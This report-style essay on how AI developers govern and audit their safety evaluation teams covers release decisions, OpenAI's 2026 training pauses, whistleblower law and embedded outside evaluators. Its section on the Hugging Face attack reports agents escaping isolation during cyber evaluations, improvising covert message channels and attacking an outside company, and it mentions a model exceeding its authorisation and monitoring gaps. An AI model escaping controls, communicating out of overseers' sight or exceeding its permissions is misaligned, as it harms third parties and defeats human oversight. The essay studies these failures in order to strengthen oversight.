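The evidence required for release should depend on whether a mistaken release or an unnecessary delay would be worse. If the model might help someone shut down a hospital's computers, an unnecessary two-week delay would do much less harm than a mistaken release, so the model team should have to show that the rate of harmful answers is low enough. If the worst likely result is a rude answer, the best estimate of that rate may be good enough.

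OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. In the hacking example, that would mean treating the model as over the limit and adding safeguards before release. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company's older framework doesn't state how sure the company must be that those safeguards work. The same argument could therefore start again over the safeguards.

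More testing may settle the dispute. In a new test of 200 trials, four or fewer successes would show that the rate is below 5%, 16 or more would show that it is above 5%, and five to 15 would leave the question open. If the true rate were 2%, the test would have about a 63% chance of showing that it is below 5%. If the true rate were 8%, the test would have roughly an even chance of showing that it is above 5%. If each trial takes eight hours and the company can run 20 at once, the test takes 80 hours, a short delay that someone needs the authority to order.

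If the model team and the evaluators still disagree when a release is due, and the executive who should decide is unavailable, the outcome depends on the default rule. If the release goes ahead unless someone stops it, the model team benefits from prolonging the argument. If the release must wait for a signature, an evaluator without a veto can still block it by continuing to ask for more tests.

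A company can limit both kinds of stalling by requiring a signed decision before any release and sending any dispute unresolved after five working days to a named board member. The person who signs should also have to record which side had the burden of proof and how the evidence met it.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule OpenAI has adopted for pausing training and testing. When the company's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue.

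OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends this idea to whole training runs. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them.

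### Testing GPT-4o in 2024

A company may set a release date before it has the results of its safety tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, to meet a launch date in May. According to the newspaper, the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

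OpenAI describes a much longer process in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The company gave more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release.

Both accounts can be true. Outsiders may have spent months finding faults in unfinished versions while the internal team had a week to measure the dangers of a nearly final one. The outsiders' work gave engineers faults to fix, but it couldn't replace that measurement. If the internal team had found something serious late in the week, it would have had to ask the company to cancel a launch that many people were already preparing for.

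### The pause in August 2026

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. So the evaluators' results reached decision-makers quickly, and they acted before they had proof that the model had these capabilities.

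On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold until the company could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reports that further tests led the company to conclude that the model did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had restarted the largest run on August 28.

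In July OpenAI had learned that its own agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and it cites both the break-in and the Astra evaluation results as reasons for the pause. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the Astra results alone would have led to the same pause. The August 18 post doesn't name the person or group that ordered the pause.

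OpenAI had defined a Critical threshold without working out the safeguards to go with it. It had said in its Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. Not For Private Gain criticises the company for designating Astra as Critical without having made the update, and so having to improvise protections when it needed them. The criticism seems fair. Evaluators can report that a model has reached a threshold, but if nobody has worked out what should happen next, executives have to write the rules while also deciding what to do about a valuable model.

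### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirms that the company held the model back, but gives only one reason, that it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

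This is a clearer example of a test result changing a release decision than the August pause, because the reported findings concerned the model that OpenAI held back. The tests also measured how the model behaved, which matters because a model can be too unreliable to release even when it is no more capable than its predecessor. But OpenAI hasn't described the tests or said how badly the model did, so other developers can't use the case to set their own limits.

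By November the company was describing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers in an internal test recovered the model's hidden reasoning 0.2% of the time, compared with 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards. This test measured how well the model's reasoning stayed hidden, so a reader who wants to know whether OpenAI fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 would need results from the same behaviour tests on the newer model.

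### Who noticed before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the July attack as something the models did without instructions to target Hugging Face. They were running in cyber evaluations with reduced safeguards, and got past the controls meant to isolate them. Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. Not For Private Gain puts together a chronology from OpenAI's technical report, the company's public statements and press coverage:

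| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May | A team at OpenAI saw agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanging messages on an improvised board | Nobody understood its significance at the time |
| June 27 | OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation | They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required" |
| July 4 | Agents crashed an internal server, and the company repaired it | The repair wiped the message board; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and the agents found another way to communicate |
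| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly disclosed that it had been attacked | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and said so on July 21 |

People inside OpenAI noticed at least three warning signs before the attack. It isn't public whether anyone knew about all three, or whether the responders' advice in June reached anyone who could have overruled it. Not For Private Gain also found no public information on whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier failures.

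The warnings look more obvious in hindsight. Servers often crash at technology companies, and a team that saw agents swapping messages in May may have found it more odd than dangerous. The decision on June 27 is harder to excuse, because by then the responders had connected the activity to a particular evaluation. Their advice suggests that they were asking whether they had enough reason to stop. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless or pause the evaluation, provided the warning was serious enough to trigger the rule.

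A developer can also make it easier to connect separate warnings by requiring anyone who sees an agent outside its permitted area to report it the same day to one named person with the power to stop the evaluation. That person would have received all of the May, June and July observations. The person should be from outside the team running the evaluation, because that team will want to finish its test.

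Automatic monitoring might have caught the escape sooner, but OpenAI's software for checking the models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations. After the attack, the company extended its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the new system already knowing what the agents had done, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

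On September 20, a model in training got onto the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement. By contrast, responders in June had seen a warning and let the evaluation continue.

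The summer's failures led California to sue OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute both the number and what counts as an incident.

### Protecting people who disagree

An evaluator who disagrees with a recommendation should be able to attach a written minority view that goes to the decision-maker unedited. Suppose the advisers in the hacking example conclude that four successes in 50 trials are not a clear sign of danger. One evaluator points out that two of the successes came in the last ten trials, after she had given the model better tools. Ten trials are too few to prove much, but a 20% success rate with better tools is a good reason to test further. The decision-maker would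 miss this if the report gave only the total.

OpenAI keeps a record of the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. This lets evaluators check whether the summary reflects their findings. But the appendix on decision-making doesn't provide for minority views, and because the chair can make the final decision for the group, a five-to-four split could reach the chief executive as a single recommendation.

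Evaluators also need a way to raise concerns without going through their manager, who may be the one who softened the report. OpenAI has a separate policy that lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework, and it promises to track and investigate those concerns. A good process names a person outside the evaluator's reporting line, sets a date for a reply and states where the concern goes next if the reply is late or unsatisfactory. Evaluators should also be able to use it when they aren't alleging a violation. In the hacking example, everyone may have followed the rules, and the evaluator may just disagree with the advisers.

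People will avoid this route if they expect it to hurt their careers. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly, although the company denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outside review of proposed dismissals is one of the **safeguards against retaliation**, but a manager can also punish someone with a poor rating or a dull assignment. A year after someone raises a concern, the company could have a person outside the reporting line compare that employee's pay, ratings and promotions with those of similar colleagues. There would be too few cases for statistical analysis, so the reviewer would need to read each one.

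California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most evaluation teams. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

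Large developers must also provide a way to report such concerns anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least every three months. This gives a board some chance of hearing about problems that managers would have kept to themselves, but three months can be too long to wait. The Hugging Face attack came about two months after the first signs that agents were communicating.

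Under SB 53, if an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard gives a company good reason to document its real grounds for a dismissal.

An evaluator who thinks the company misjudged four successes in 50 trials might still not have a protected complaint. She could argue that releasing the model violated the company's published framework, since the Act requires large developers to follow theirs. But if the framework leaves the decision to a "holistic judgment", as OpenAI's does, a violation would be hard to show. Not For Private Gain adds that the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the law is narrower than its Preparedness Framework, and that this document does not give the Safety Advisory Group responsibility for judging whether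 a model has crossed a threshold or has adequate safeguards. Evaluators could therefore have trouble using the law to enforce some of the company's most important promises.

The Act's list of people an employee can report to also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. An employee who took a concern to METR, for instance, might have to rely on other laws for protection. A developer that wants its staff to speak frankly with outside evaluators should promise in writing not to punish them for it, and specify any information they must keep confidential.

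## Who checks the internal team

An evaluation team can report frankly and still be wrong. It may have tested the wrong version of the model, or not known that its logging was switched off. The team can't report mistakes it doesn't know about, so someone else has to check its work. A developer can assign this to its internal audit staff, outsiders, or both.

### What internal audit would examine

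Internal audit is the third line in the three lines model, and it reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could work at a developer of advanced AI. A chief audit executive assesses the company's risks and proposes a plan of reviews, typically for the next 12 months. Once the board approves the plan, the auditors carry out the reviews and tell the board what they found.

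Listed companies and banks have long had such auditors. At AI developers, Gomez and colleagues found information security certificates and outside tests of particular models, but little evidence that anyone was checking governance or compliance with the safety frameworks.

Auditors might check an evaluation team by picking three models released in the past year and working backwards from each release decision. They would compare the version label in the test logs with the one on the released model, check the dates, and trace every serious finding to a fix or a signed decision not to fix it. For one model, they might find that the evaluators tested version 41 but the company released version 43, and that nobody had asked whether the two later rounds of training mattered.

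Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audits into three levels:

| Level | What the auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability evaluations reflect the model's real behaviour, and whether filters and refusals work | Quickly, as people invent new attacks | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium | Medium |
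| Governance | Who makes decisions, who hears about problems, and whether the company keeps its published promises | Slowest | Low | Low |

The events before the Hugging Face attack show why the level of an audit matters. OpenAI's software for checking its models' written reasoning was not running on the evaluations from which the agents escaped. A model-level audit would have tested how well the agents could hack, and could have missed this gap. A system-level audit could have caught it by comparing a list of all evaluations with a list of those the software covered. Governance-level auditors might have asked who had to agree before incident responders advised that an evaluation could continue.

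Each level also has a weakness. A system-level audit can establish whether the company would notice a successful attack on a safeguard, but not how often such attacks succeed. A company can pass a governance-level audit while its technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company that had a major data breach in 2017. It had risk registers and written incident policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

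Auditing at all three levels gives the best coverage and costs the most. A developer that can't afford this could start with the system and governance levels, because few people seem to be auditing those, while outside testers already do some of the model-level work. The ratings in the table are judgements based on audit practice in other industries, and no AI developer has published results that would test them.

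### Whether auditors have the technical skill

Many internal auditors come from accounting or information technology and may not be able to tell a good test of biological knowledge from a bad one. This concern is strongest for model-level audits, which Gomez and colleagues acknowledge need scarce AI safety specialists. It is weaker for system-level audits, where ordinary computer security auditing skills transfer well, and weakest for governance audits.

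Suppose an evaluation team carried out 400 test runs last year, and the monitoring was off in 20 of them. An auditor who checks 30 runs at random has about an 80% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The auditor needs no knowledge of machine learning for this check, but couldn't tell from it whether the monitoring would have recognised an escape in the other 380 runs.

The company could recruit auditors from the evaluation team, who would understand the tests but might audit controls they had helped design. Gomez and colleagues point to guidance for banks, which sets a cooling-off period before someone may audit their old work. In a small field, that could temporarily rule out most qualified people.

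Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which the company employs the chief audit executive and hires outside specialists for particular reviews. The internal staff know the company and follow up on fixes, while the specialists supply technical skill. Outsourcing the whole function is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but the outside firm knows less about the company and has to see more of its confidential information. The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

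Co-sourcing also lets the company withhold its most sensitive material from the outside specialists, which can weaken their review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging the company's work, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than on the underlying evidence, according to Gomez and colleagues. A specialist working this way can find gaps in the company's reasoning but will have trouble detecting false answers.

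The objection is a good reason not to have accountants assess a biology test on their own, but it doesn't justify going without internal audit, since many of the failures worth finding are things like missing logs and late reports.

### How often to audit, and what auditors may see

Across industries, auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major AI model comes out about every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. Risks can change just as quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model, but by November it described a campaign in which AI had carried out most of the work.

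Auditing everything each quarter would take evaluators away from testing, because every audit involves interviews, document requests and follow-up. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such frequent reviews for the highest-risk areas and the period after a serious incident. They also describe a shorter, narrower review that takes six to eight weeks, and continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks controls. Even the shorter review can be too slow for a single model. Google DeepMind released Flash model cards about three weeks apart in summer 2026, so auditors who started on one model would have reported after the company had replaced it.

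A developer could have the things that change fastest checked most often. Software could check daily that monitoring covers every evaluation, and auditors could review the evaluation team's reporting line once a year and again after any reorganisation. Between annual audits, the auditors could also pick one capability evaluation without notice and examine it in depth.

Auditors can work from four kinds of information, each more revealing and riskier to share than the one before. Organisation charts and policies show what is supposed to happen. Internal reports and the designs of controls show how the company intends to make it happen. Interviews, incident records and test results give some idea of whether it did, and logs and code allow the auditors to check for themselves. For example, auditors who see only charts and policies can confirm that the company has a rule about held-out tests,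 but they need access logs to confirm that nobody on the model team has opened the tests.

Letting an auditor read a held-out test adds another person who could leak it. Gomez and colleagues list ways to limit this risk, such as giving different auditors different levels of access, having them read sensitive material in a secure room, and ending their access after a fixed time.

### Three kinds of outside check

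Internal auditors are still employees, so outsiders may doubt a favourable report from them. Checks by people from other organisations differ mainly in access, funding and freedom to publish:

| Who checks | Access | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned testers | What the developer supplies for a particular test | Usually the developer | The contract may require the developer's consent to publish confidential information |
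| Auditors under the proposed AI Assurance Levels | More at each level, including training processes, governance records and staff interviews | Often the developer, though the proposal calls for alternatives | A summary or redacted report for the public, and the full report for the board and executives |
| Embedded evaluators | Continuing access inside the company, within an agreed scope | Varies | Varies, usually with some right for the developer to redact |

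Commissioned testing usually starts from a claim the developer already believes. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical capabilities and protections. Such testing is useful, but a tester who receives the claim and the model may never learn about a problem the claim doesn't cover.

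Time can limit outsiders as much as access does. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong.

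*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a more systematic check, in which auditors with deep access to confidential information verify a developer's claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. Four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the result. At the lower levels, the auditors' conclusions mainly cover one system. Auditors rely less on what the company tells them at each higher level, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company.

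Brundage and colleagues consider level 1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. They suggest level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires more confidential information and covers risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The levels would help readers interpret audit findings that are worded the same way. Suppose two audit reports both say the auditors found no sign of skipped tests. The first auditor asked the head of the evaluation team and read her reports, while the second extracted the test logs and compared them with the release dates. Without a stated level, a reader might give both findings the same weight.

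Under the proposal, audit findings would also lapse when the assumptions behind them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies, would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

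Several of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain business under such a system. The paper's case for the system relies largely on experience in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that a level 2 audit of an AI developer finds faults that a level 1 audit misses.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar promise. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

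The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. By October 8, Anthropic's position seemed to have shifted in some of the talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval of whole reports and would redact only confidential information.

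Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the consulting company's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet a standard that a group of evaluators had proposed in an open letter, which was that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Anthropic also treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic could refuse to approve a critical report by a firm that has a commercial reason to keep it happy. In October Anthropic was still working out the rules on access and reporting, and was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

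OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two public reports; limits on contact with staff |
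| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | Editorial control, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them | Not stated | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

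Transluce comes closest to checking an internal evaluation team. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected evaluations and many records of past tests. They can ask for more, and will publish what they requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

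The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, such as a finding that OpenAI's tests miss deception in one. The Safety and Security Committee would still see such a finding, because it receives the full, unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. How well this arrangement checks OpenAI's internal team therefore depends largely on whether the committee acts on the reports.

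Contact with employees is more restricted. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), researchers said the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

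Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring tool was off for a week. If Apollo can't see the relevant logs and OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

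Staff may also keep quiet when the rules allow them to talk. Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). OpenAI disputed his account.

OpenAI replied to the critics that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The assessors will receive material that outsiders normally don't, including unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on the assignment. No law required OpenAI to offer this. But Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise.

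As thezvi points out, nobody in the first phase is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Goodfire's assignment is closer to helping the model team than to checking it. The two assessments that examine OpenAI's methods most broadly, by Apollo and Transluce, cover whether models misbehave and how well the company tests for that. None of the four assessments would show whether the biology evaluators got the testing time they were promised.

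### Whether evaluators stay independent after a long stay

Like the bank risk managers whom Kaplan and Mikes described, embedded evaluators could come to identify with the people they work alongside. No study has yet measured this effect at AI developers, because the arrangement is too new.

Some of the pressure on outside assessors comes from wanting to be invited back. Transluce plans a larger assessment with broader access in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI, so its staff may be negotiating the second assessment while writing up the first. They may well be just as blunt, but OpenAI has some influence over them even though it doesn't pay them, because it can decline to renew the agreement.

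Previous collaboration can have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which Apollo stress-tested training meant to stop models from scheming. That experience will help Apollo's team know where to look, but the team will also be judging a programme to which Apollo has contributed research.

The companies' fear of leaks could make evaluators more dependent on them. According to Reuters, measures under discussion included having employees observe the embedded teams and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An evaluator who sees only one developer for two years has nothing to compare it with and may come to see its habits as normal. The English intensive care units in the Matching Michigan study made this mistake when assessing only themselves.

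Most evaluators probably don't yet stay long enough to lose their independence. Six days was too short to read the evidence about Hugging Face, and six weeks is a short time to understand another company's alignment tests. A developer could get much of the benefit of a long stay by replacing people gradually. If a team of six changed two members every four months, each person would stay for a year, and two would always be fairly new. Fixed-term funding that the developer couldn't cut after a bad report would address the other source of pressure.

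### What the rules require

Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers responsibility for managing serious risks. Gomez and colleagues explain that companies that sign the code must define, assign and document who assesses whether their processes for identifying, reducing and monitoring these risks are adequate. The results have to reach the board or an equivalent body. A signatory could use internal auditors, an outside firm or both, and can decide how to organise them. The board would at least know who was responsible for finding problems, but a company could give that job to someone with few staff and little technical knowledge.

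Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028. A company preparing for it should check in the statute who may choose and pay the auditor, what makes an auditor independent, and whether the audit includes testing models or only checks that the company followed its published framework. These details will determine whether the law produces something like a level 2 audit or a yearly review of paperwork. Developers also have time to rehearse an audit, which would show whether they are keeping the records an auditor would need.

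On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Because the pledge allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could meet it by hiring someone to test a single model, without having its own decisions examined. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro.

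The accord is voluntary, so the signatories largely choose their own assessors and set the terms. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on and depend on the companies they assess. Researchers told NPR that even good tests reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. This limits outside evaluators as much as internal ones, and more access wouldn't fix it.

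### Judging a team from its documents

Most people who want to judge an evaluation team have no inside access and must rely on what the company publishes. Stelling and colleagues' scoring of safety frameworks is the most detailed attempt to judge companies from published material. Risk governance was one of its four areas, alongside identifying, analysing and treating risks.

The companies' low scores matter because nobody can hold a company to a promise it never made. But a scorer reading a framework can learn only whether the company has described an audit, not whether an auditor ever received the logs. Written policies can impress a reader even when practice falls short of them, as Equifax's would have. A developer that published two pages on internal audit but never carried one out would score higher than one that audited its evaluation team every quarter but published nothing about it.

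Someone with enough standing to ask the company for more, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, should request:

1. The full evaluation report on one recently released model, with its version label, the test dates and the raw results behind one important claim.
2. The latest internal audit of the evaluation team, and a list of the problems that remain open.
3. A list of the past year's evaluations, and a separate list, taken from the monitoring system, of those it covered.
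4. The parts of each outside evaluator's contract that deal with payment, approval of staff, redaction and publication.
5. Every request for access that the company refused an outside evaluator, with the reason.
6. One finding that changed a release and one that the company overruled, with the signed explanation for each.
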